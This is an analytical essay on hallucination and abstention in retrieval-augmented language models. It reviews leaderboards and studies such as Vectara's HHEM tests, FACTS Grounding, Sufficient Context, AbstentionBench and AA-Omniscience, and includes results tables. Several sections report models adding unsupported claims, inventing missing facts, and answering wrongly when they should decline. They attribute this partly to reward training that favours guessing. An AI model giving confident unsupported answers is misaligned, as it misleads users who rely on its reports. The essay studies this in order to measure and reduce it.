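Vectara, which sells retrieval systems and tools for detecting unsupported statements, has ranked models since 2023 by how often they make such statements. Each model writes a short summary of an article, and the current prompt includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way, though most of the statements in such a summary may still be supported. The model always receives the right article, so retrieval errors don't affect the rate.

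The original test for Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, and by 2025 the leading models had similar scores near the top. In the last dated table for that test, from 12 August 2025, the reasoning model o3-mini had a hallucination rate of 0.8% at its high setting. In November 2025, Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are difficult texts, including technical manuals.

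Rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest and cheapest models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 was not much higher, so even a very large model could have a low rate. These results are from November 2025 and include no models released in 2026.

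The articles are not public, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking whether HHEM was right about a particular summary. Vectara has a commercial interest in showing that unsupported statements are common and that its detector finds them. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom have worked at Vectara, compared the older leaderboard with human annotations of ten models and found that the leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order. FaithJudge got six pairs wrong. The new leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may do better than the open one.

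### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The leaderboard compares models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether reasoning itself adds unsupported statements. Pairs of related models are more informative. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* gives four such pairs, all on the older test.

| Model without reasoning | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
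| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

The reasoning model did worse in every comparison, but only two of the gaps are large. With about 1,000 articles, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is nine summaries, which could easily be chance. The gap between the Gemini models is even smaller.

DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, so their weights hold nearly the same facts. Those facts alone can't explain why R1's rate is almost four times as high. Something in the later training must have made R1 more likely to use them.

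Vectara then tested V3 with and without reasoning. When the prompt told V3 to think step by step, its rate fell from 3.9% to 1.5%. When V3 was given the reasoning that R1 had written about the same article, its rate was 3.3%, close to the original 3.9%. This is good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself produce unsupported statements, and in V3 it seems to have prevented some. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, because V3 had no special training to reason, and Vectara reports no run of R1 with its reasoning removed.

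Vectara suggests that R1 was "overhelping", and its examples fit that description. One source contains only the title *Weekly Idol* and a sentence naming the show's two hosts, a comedian and a rapper. In its summary, R1 added that the show was South Korean and on television, which is true but not in the source. In other summaries, R1 added that the film *Rio* is animated, that plants in a "grow house" were cannabis, and that a disease with 150,000 reported cases by 14 March was COVID-19. Vectara calls such additions benign, meaning that general knowledge supports them and a reader would accept or even welcome them.

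Five people then reviewed 50 pairs of summaries. Each pair covered the same article, and HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's.

| Summaries out of 50 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| With a hallucination | 46 | 19 |
| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

R1 had 27 more faulty summaries than V3, and 26 of those were benign, so in this sample R1 was hardly more likely than V3 to write something a reader would object to. The sample is small and far from random. The pairs were selected using HHEM, which is good at spotting benign additions, so the sample may include too many of these, as Vectara acknowledges. Still, HHEM had presumably flagged R1 in most of the pairs, which should have made R1 look worse on serious errors too.

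### Why a true addition still counts

The article about *Weekly Idol* does not mention a country, so "South Korean" is unsupported, like the help desk's comparison with the law. A reader can tell a benign addition from a harmful one only by checking other sources. Of R1's 46 faulty summaries, 13 contained harmful or at least unwelcome errors.

Even a one-word addition can matter. In the cannabis example, the model inferred the plant from the phrase "grow house" and the arrest. The inference was correct, but a newspaper would be taking a risk if it printed that detail about a named suspect based on that source alone. Additions can also spread if a company stores summaries and later searches them. The added detail becomes part of the record, and a later answer can repeat it while being completely faithful to the stored summary.

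Many readers would still want some of these additions. A summary that explains what *Weekly Idol* is helps someone who has never heard of it. Someone deciding whether to accept a job may care more about how the leave compares with the law than about the number of days. But a lawyer checking a contract, or a nurse reading a patient's notes, needs to know that every detail came from the document. An interface could serve both kinds of reader by marking the comparison as general knowledge and keeping it out of the cited sentence, although Vectara's test would presumably still count it as an error.

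### Different judges, different rankings

Model judges may fail to flag the statement that *Weekly Idol* is South Korean, which the article never mentions, because the fact is in their training data. Vectara compared automated judges with human reviewers on the 50 pairs. A model judge that assessed each summary as a whole matched the reviewers' verdicts on only 14% of R1's summaries, but on 78% when prompted to go sentence by sentence. HHEM matched on 88%, which Vectara presents as a reason to use it. But the reviewers found fault with 46 of the 50 R1 summaries, so a detector that flagged every summary would have matched on 92%. On V3's summaries, HHEM matched on 70%, and a detector that flagged none would have matched on 62%.

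How models compare also depends on the judge. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* scored the same summaries with HHEM and, following the method of Google's FACTS project, with pairs of general models.

| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37% | 2.99% | 1.00% | 1.49% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09% | 1.99% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
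| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89% | 2.69% | 1.39% | 1.89% |

With general models as judges, the gap between R1 and V3 shrinks from 10.4 points to between 1.1 and 1.4, small enough that chance could explain it. The order of o1 and GPT-4o reverses, with o1, the reasoning model, scoring slightly better.

Reasoning models do even better on FaithJudge. These are some of the rates *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* reports across summaries, answers to questions and overviews of structured records.

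| Model | Reasoning model? | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 6.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Yes | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.94% |
| o3-mini, high setting | Yes | 12.52% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.85% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | No | 16.44% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | No | 20.74% |

The judge here, o3-mini, shows little sign of favouring its own answers. When Tamber and colleagues compared three judges, o3-mini ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash ahead of itself, as did Llama 4 Maverick. A more important limitation is that FaithJudge usually misses benign additions. It flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries that people had labelled benign on the hardest set. If R1's extra errors are mostly of this kind, a test that misses 60% of them will make R1 look much more faithful than HHEM does, and both leaderboards can be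 roughly right about what they measure.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests whether a long response stays within a document in the prompt while doing what the user asked. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, the test has 1,719 examples from areas such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, and leaves out tasks that need mathematics or complex reasoning. The judges first decide whether a response is eligible and then whether the document supports it, so a model gains nothing by barely answering to avoid errors.

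*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for a second version with better judges. It also tests the same models on hard factual questions from memory and on questions that require web search, so their faithfulness can be compared with their other abilities.

| Model | Staying within a document | Recall from memory | Answering with search |
|---|---|---|---|
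| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% | 66.2% |

Reasoning models are at both the top and the bottom of the table. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scores better than o3 and o4-mini but much worse than GPT-5. OpenAI evidently changed something between o3 and GPT-5 that affected the scores more than whether a model reasons. The ranking calls for some caution because Google's models take three of the top four places on Google's test, though GPT-5 ties with two of them.

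Across the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, those that recalled more from parametric knowledge also tended to be better at staying within a document. The correlation is about 0.33, which is too weak in so small a group to count as evidence of a benefit, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing more made models less faithful. Gemini 3 Pro does fit that concern to some extent, because it recalls far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and is 20 points better with search, but scores about five points lower on staying within a document.

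### Does length explain the gap?

A model that writes more has more chances to add something. If each claim has the same small chance $e$ of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one such claim is

$$1 - (1-e)^n$$

If R1 and V3 had the same $e$, R1's summaries would need 3.9 times as many claims as V3's to produce rates of 14.3% and 3.9%. That seems unlikely, since both models were following the same instruction to be concise. In Vectara's published examples, R1 wrote single sentences, and the error was usually one extra word.

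The newer Vectara test leaves a little more room for length. A rate of 10% instead of 3.3% would take about three times as many claims. The prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the length of the article, so for a 1,000-word article one model would have to use all 200 words while the other stopped at about 65. Length might account for part of the gap between particular models, but probably not for all of it. (The length of the article matters too, since rates rise with it, but every model gets the same articles.)

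On FACTS Grounding, length could matter much more. Most responses contain several claims and failure rates above 50% are common, so a small difference in the number of claims can noticeably change a model's score. By the same formula, o3 would need to make only 29% more claims per response than GPT-4.1 for length to explain the gap between o3's score of 36.2% and GPT-4.1's 45.6%. It would need to make 2.8 times as many claims as GPT-5 to explain the much larger gap between o3 and GPT-5. The calculation treats every failure as an unsupported claim, although some responses fail because they do not address the request.

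### What a high score can hide

A system can raise its faithfulness score without becoming more useful. Tamber and colleagues point out that a summariser that copied the whole article would never hallucinate. A help desk would also score perfectly if it answered every question by pasting in the handbook, or if it repeated an outdated 16-week policy from that handbook.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, measured how changing the parts of a RAG system affects faithfulness and retrieval quality. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the retrieved text supports. Retrieval quality runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the relevant documents come first in the results. They tested four complete systems on questions from three public datasets. GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers, so differences in the scores come from the system around the model.

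| System | Retrieval quality | Faithfulness | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.541 | 0.524 | 0.7 seconds |
| Standard | 0.860 | 0.739 | 5.3 seconds |
| Balanced | 0.840 | 0.911 | 12.3 seconds |
| Max-Reliable | 0.804 | 0.916 | 14.2 seconds |

The most elaborate system scored higher than the standard one on faithfulness (0.92 versus 0.74) but lower on retrieval quality (0.80 versus 0.86). A company that looked only at faithfulness would choose the elaborate system and miss its weaker retrieval. Across the wider set of configurations, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). As the collection grew from 5,000 to 200,000 documents, retrieval got worse in the simpler systems, but faithfulness did not steadily decline. Levy and colleagues suggest that when the best document drops out of the results, others often contain enough to support an answer. With a handbook,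 however, the replacement could be last year's version, and an answer faithful to it could be out of date.

The two most faithful systems check their evidence in up to three rounds before they answer, so extra steps can improve faithfulness when a system uses them for checking. These systems also use different answer prompts from the standard system, which may account for part of the gain. But some of the checks that Levy and colleagues tried lowered faithfulness, because a failed check led the system to discard evidence, in one case 14 of 15 passages.

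GPT-5.1 also scored its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the four systems in the same order, which supports the comparison between them. The exact scores are less reliable. When Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 of the answers with the same instructions, the correlation between its scores and GPT-5.1's was only 0.44. A company can use such a judge to compare two versions of its help desk, but a score of 0.92 from one judge may not mean the same as 0.92 from another.

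## What models do when the retrieved text is missing, irrelevant or wrong

A help desk can follow its handbook only if the search finds the right page. The search may return nothing, irrelevant passages or incorrect ones. A strict interface, which answers only from its context, should handle these cases differently from a knowledgeable assistant, which may also use what it learned in training.

| What the search returned | Strict interface | Knowledgeable assistant |
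|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Declines to answer | Gives the legal minimum of 12 weeks, labelled as general knowledge |
| The page on annual holiday | Declines to answer | Points out that the page doesn't cover parental leave, and may add the legal minimum |
| A 2021 policy granting 16 weeks, since replaced | Answers "16 weeks" and cites the policy | Answers "16 weeks" and warns that the policy may be out of date |

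Abstention means declining to answer because the context does not settle the question. It is easiest when the search returns nothing, since the software can then send a fixed reply without calling the model. But a vector search usually returns something, because it picks the highest-scoring passages, however low they score, unless the developer sets a minimum score. If an employee handbook has no page on parental leave, for example, a model asked about it will usually get pages about something else and has to detect that they don't answer the question.

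### When a context is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a model has enough information to answer a question. Context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. The answer may require combining facts, but not guessing at a connection. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

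By this test, the page on annual holiday is insufficient for the question about parental leave. A page that grants 18 weeks to "eligible employees" is insufficient on its own for someone who joined last month, but sufficient when combined with the page that defines eligibility. The outdated policy is sufficient because it contains a plausible answer, and the definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A sufficiency check can therefore catch missing and irrelevant text but not wrong text.

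Because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true, a system can run the check while it is in use, when nobody knows the right answer yet. To test whether software could do this, Joren and colleagues hand-labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Many of the insufficient contexts mentioned the person or thing the question was about. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Searching the context for the known right answer agreed on 81%, but a live help desk could not use this method because it wouldn't have the answer to search for.

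### Wrong answers in place of abstention

Five models then answered the same 115 questions. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Right, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
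| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

The more capable models made fewer mistakes when the context was sufficient, but capability made no consistent difference when it was insufficient. In the insufficient case, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered wrongly about twice as often as Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper version, which fits the worry that extra capability adds error. But GPT-4o had the lowest rate of wrong answers, and Gemma, the weakest of the five models, did about as badly as Claude. Each question accounts for about two percentage points here, so only the larger gaps mean much.

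Small models do not necessarily abstain when they lack the information to answer. Joren and colleagues also tested a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts. Given the retrieved passages, it answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, got 59.4% wrong and abstained on only 11.8%, even though the passages were insufficient for more than half of the questions and the model had little knowledge of its own to draw on.

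Models also abstained less once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But some of the drop is appropriate, because a model that has found the answer should stop declining. The 100% matches Gemini's rate on a set of questions about current events, where refusing to answer without documents was reasonable. The wrong answers models gave when the context was insufficient are better evidence of overconfidence.

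Declining every time the context is insufficient would also mean losing some correct answers. On the larger question sets, the stronger models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Sometimes the answer came from training. Other times the question offered only two options, or the passages supplied one of the facts needed and the model supplied the other. None of these answers is acceptable in a strict interface, because the context doesn't support them. If an employee asks whether contractors get parental leave and the model answers "no" based on a page about annual holiday, the answer has a fair chance of being right, but the employee has no way to check it.

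### Choosing which questions to answer

The selective method that Joren and colleagues propose tries to keep the good guesses and drop the bad ones. It combines two signals. One is the model's own confidence in its answer, which the system gets by asking for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. (For open models, it samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is right.) The other is a yes-or-no label for sufficient context, from a separate 24-billion-parameter model. A logistic regression turns the two into an estimated chance that the answer is wrong:

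$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 u + w_2 v)}}$$

Here $u$ is the model's confidence, $v$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from questions with known answers. The system declines if the estimate is above a threshold the developer chooses.

With invented weights of 2, −3 and −1.5, an answer with confidence 0.8 has an estimated 13% chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient and 40% if it is not. With a threshold of 30%, the system gives the answer in the first case and declines in the second. At a confidence of 0.99, the estimate without sufficient context drops to 27%, so the system answers. Because the method predicts whether an answer is correct, it will sometimes let through an answer that no passage supports. A company that needs evidence for every answer should have the system decline whenever the context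 is labeled insufficient, regardless of confidence.

Adding the label improved accuracy over confidence alone in most settings. For Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, the gain was more than 10% when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same set, it was more than 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where the label's weight in the regression was zero.

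The labelling model could read only about 1,600 tokens at a time, so the system split each context into pieces and called the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. It would wrongly call the new employee's context insufficient if the 18 weeks and the definition of eligibility landed in different pieces. A labeller that reads the whole context at once avoids this problem but costs more to run. The method's practical advantage over training a model to abstain is that it leaves the model unchanged. A company can adjust the threshold for payroll questions without changing it for questions about the canteen.

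### Passages about something else

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports a much stricter pattern. The study is about altered documents, but its control conditions are more useful here than its main experiment. It used a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The model received three passages per question and was told to answer only from them or otherwise reply "Not enough information". In one control, the passages were true but off topic. In another, the model received no passages and was told to answer from its own knowledge.

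| Condition | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the normal search | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| No passages, own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| True but irrelevant passages | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

When the retrieved passages were irrelevant, the model abstained in all 147 runs, even when its weights held the relevant facts. A strict interface should behave this way, and an ordinary instruction was enough to produce this behavior without special training.

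The model answered correctly about six percentage points more often with no passages than with the normal search. Fasolino attributes this to questions where the search missed the relevant passages. When asked what team Kaepernick played for, the model answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. However, the model gave more wrong answers without passages, 24 in 147 runs compared with 15. If a wrong answer does more harm than an unanswered question, the normal search is the better choice.

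The six-point difference is weak evidence for any general claim. It amounts to nine runs, the 147 runs used only 37 different questions, and the two conditions had different prompts. The questions were also about famous people and places, which favors answering from memory. The same model would have had nothing useful to recall about a company's own leave policy.

The perfect abstention is harder to reconcile with the results of Joren and colleagues, whose models answered wrongly in 15% to 40% of cases with insufficient context. The two studies used different models, prompts and passages. Fasolino used passages on other subjects, while many of the insufficient contexts in the 115 labelled cases were close to the question. A page headed "Leave" that covers only annual holiday is easier to mistake for an answer about parental leave than a passage about the Eiffel Tower, and a working retriever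 is more likely to return it.

### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them worse at noticing that a fact is missing, although working through a problem step by step should help. The test has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises or leave out necessary details. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and giving a partial answer or pointing out what is missing counts as abstaining.

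They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model built from it |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | s1.1 |

Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where the reasoning models are strongest. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems. The reasoning models often invented the deleted information and went on to solve the problem. Raising s1.1's limit on reasoning tokens from 512 to 4,096 made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not help it abstain, and it abstained less on one set of word problems. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

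The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't. It also cites a 2025 study by Song, Shi and Zhao that found reasoning models were worse at abstaining. The finding therefore does not depend on a single test, but all three studies date from 2025 and do not cover models from late 2026.

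Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in this kind of training teaches models to guess. A right answer typically earns a point and everything else earns nothing, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. A separate comparison supports this explanation. Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded checkable answers. Earlier stages had mostly improved its abstention, but made it worse on questions whose context lacked a key detail. That exception is unfortunate for retrieval, because a failed search leaves the model with this kind of context.

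Jin and colleagues used a reward of the same form to train models to search, based only on whether the final answer matched the reference answer. Such training does not reward a model for telling an employee that the handbook doesn't cover the question.

Model size mattered much less than training. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without making them decline many more questions they should have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but a help desk could use one today. The scores come from an 8-billion-parameter judge model that agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so they are reliable only for large differences.

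### Knowing a lot and admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests more recent models with AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. A version from October 2026 has 3,000 harder questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the models get no documents or search tools, so the test measures whether they can answer from memory and whether they admit it when they can't.

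The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. A model that gets 90% of questions right and guesses wrongly at the rest has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 10% right, gets 18% wrong and declines the other 72% has a rate of 20%, although it gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining doesn't change it. Answering raises the expected net score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

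In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of answers right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
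|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

When Claude Fable 5.1 did not answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions than Claude Fable 5.1, but also about 17 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon was even more cautious. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

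Knowledge and overconfidence sometimes both increase from one version of a model to the next. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score did not change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points on the test over Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

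Still, more knowledge does not have to bring more guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test was new, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates and Grok 4 was the most accurate. A year later, Anthropic's models were the most accurate and Google's were the best at indicating when they lacked an answer. The best net score rose from 4.8 in the original study to 44 on the older questions by September 2026, so the strongest models have improved a great deal on the two measures combined.

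In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. This shows that a model with about a billion parameters can decline when it should. It is weaker evidence for a limited interface, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, and a model this small can presumably answer few of the questions correctly. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral was also small, and it guessed constantly. How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty seems to matter more than the model's size.

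None of this shows how the same models behave when given documents. The small Llama that Fasolino tested never declined when told to use its own knowledge and always declined when told to use irrelevant passages. The first behavior would give it a hallucination rate of 100% by AA-Omniscience's measure, but the second is what a strict interface should do. A company choosing a help desk model should therefore test how often each candidate declines with the company's own passages and prompt.

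### Obedience and discretion

When the retrieved text is missing or irrelevant, both sides of the debate can accept the reply "the handbook doesn't cover this", and they disagree only about whether the model may add something from memory. They disagree more when the text is wrong. A model that always follows its sources will repeat the outdated figure of 16 weeks with a valid citation. A model allowed to judge its sources may reject a wrong page, but it may also reject a correct one, for instance because 18 weeks looks wrong next to the legal minimum of 12.

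As in the earlier trade-off, letting the model overrule retrieved text reduces total errors only if it corrects more errors than it adds. If 5% of the retrieved pages are wrong and the model corrects half of them, it must overrule fewer than about 2.6% of the correct pages. In a well-kept handbook where only 1% of pages are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.5% at the same correction rate.

If the retrieved text is wrong about a private fact, such as a company's leave policy, the model has no right answer in memory to correct it with. At most, it can use its general knowledge to flag the text as doubtful. Tests that alter a single fact tend to hide this limit because they use facts that models have already learned, such as the capital of Poland.

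The model can avoid most of the dispute by raising a doubt about the retrieved text without overruling it. It can give the 16 weeks, name the 2021 policy as the source and add that the policy may have changed. The answer stays faithful to the page, and the employee knows to check. Extra capability helps here, because the model has to notice the date and understand why it matters. It also has to use such warnings sparingly, because employees would soon learn to ignore them if they appeared on every answer.

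Current models do not yet reliably notice when the retrieved text is wrong. In Gruenbaum and colleagues' test, they almost never picked the right record when no label identified it, so companies still need to date their pages and remove old versions.

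## Can a model be trained or constrained to keep to its sources?

A company can't delete the legal minimum of 12 weeks from a general-purpose model the way it can delete an outdated policy from its files. One response is to build models that never learn such facts, as in the LMLM experiments. Another is to keep the knowledge and try to make the model answer "18 weeks" whenever the handbook gives that figure. If developers can do this reliably, there is much less reason to prefer a model that knows little. Researchers have tried methods ranging from adding a sentence to the prompt to adding new components inside the network.

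### Instructions and required quotations

An instruction to answer only from the passages is easy to add and sometimes enough. Given this instruction, GPT-5.5 and four other recent models followed every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's test. Smaller models can be sensitive to the wording. One prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator thinks, so the help desk would be asked how long the handbook's author thinks leave lasts. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) used this prompt with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages with altered facts. Exactly correct answers rose from 22.5% to 57.3% on the part where each answer depends on a chain of altered facts.

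On FaithEval, the same prompt probably changed how the model phrased its answers more than which answers it chose. Exactly correct answers fell from 53.1% to 15.1% with the prompt. But Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, also tested it with Llama 3.1 on FaithEval, accepting any response that contained the right answer, and the score rose from 63.3% to 68.1%.

A developer can also require an exact quotation for every statement. The answer "18 weeks" would then have to come with the words "Employees may take 18 weeks" and a page number. Ordinary software can search the page for the quoted words and reject the answer if they are missing. A model that answers "12 weeks" would have to invent a quotation, which the software would catch, or quote a sentence that doesn't support the answer, which a reader could notice.

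Langlais and colleagues compare two ways of producing quotations. Anthropic's citation mode, introduced in January 2025, seems to divide each source into pieces and have the model output only a piece's identifier, which the software then replaces with the original text. This prevents misquotation, but the inserted piece may be a whole paragraph. The Pleias-RAG models write the quotation themselves, so they can quote only the few words that matter, but they can also get those words wrong. Langlais and colleagues had to remove invented citations from their first training examples.

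An accurate quotation may still not support the answer. For example, a model could quote "Employees may take 18 weeks" in answer to a contractor, who is not an employee. A model may also choose an answer first and then find a quotation for it, as some models do with citations. Langlais and colleagues taught quotation along with several other skills and did not measure its effect separately. Sun and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect support for using quotations, because contradictions had little effect when a model only had to copy the relevant sentence. Asking for the quotation before the answer might therefore help, since the model would already have written "18" before stating the length of leave.

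### Context-aware decoding

Prompts work only as well as the model follows them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed the way the model picks each token instead. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once with only the question. It then favours the tokens that the passage made more likely:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

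Here $c$ is the passage, $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and zero gives ordinary decoding. Equivalently, the rule takes a token's probability with the passage, raised to the power $1+\alpha$, divides it by the token's probability without the passage, raised to the power $\alpha$, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

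Suppose the help desk model is choosing between "12" and "18", and even with the handbook page in its prompt, it gives slightly more probability to the number the page doesn't support. With $\alpha = 1$, the calculation is as follows.

| Next token | Without the page | With the page | Adjusted score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 | 0.86 |

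Ordinary decoding would pick "12". The page raised the probability of "18" from 0.10 to 0.45, and the method amplifies that increase enough to make "18" the most likely answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, "18" would still be the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.69.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions with altered passages from Longpre and colleagues. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the altered fact.

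| Model | Parameters (billions) | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 13 | 18.8 | 36.9 |
| OPT | 30 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 3 | 19.1 | 41.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 20 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA | 13 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA | 30 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 | 3 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| FLAN-T5 | 11 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

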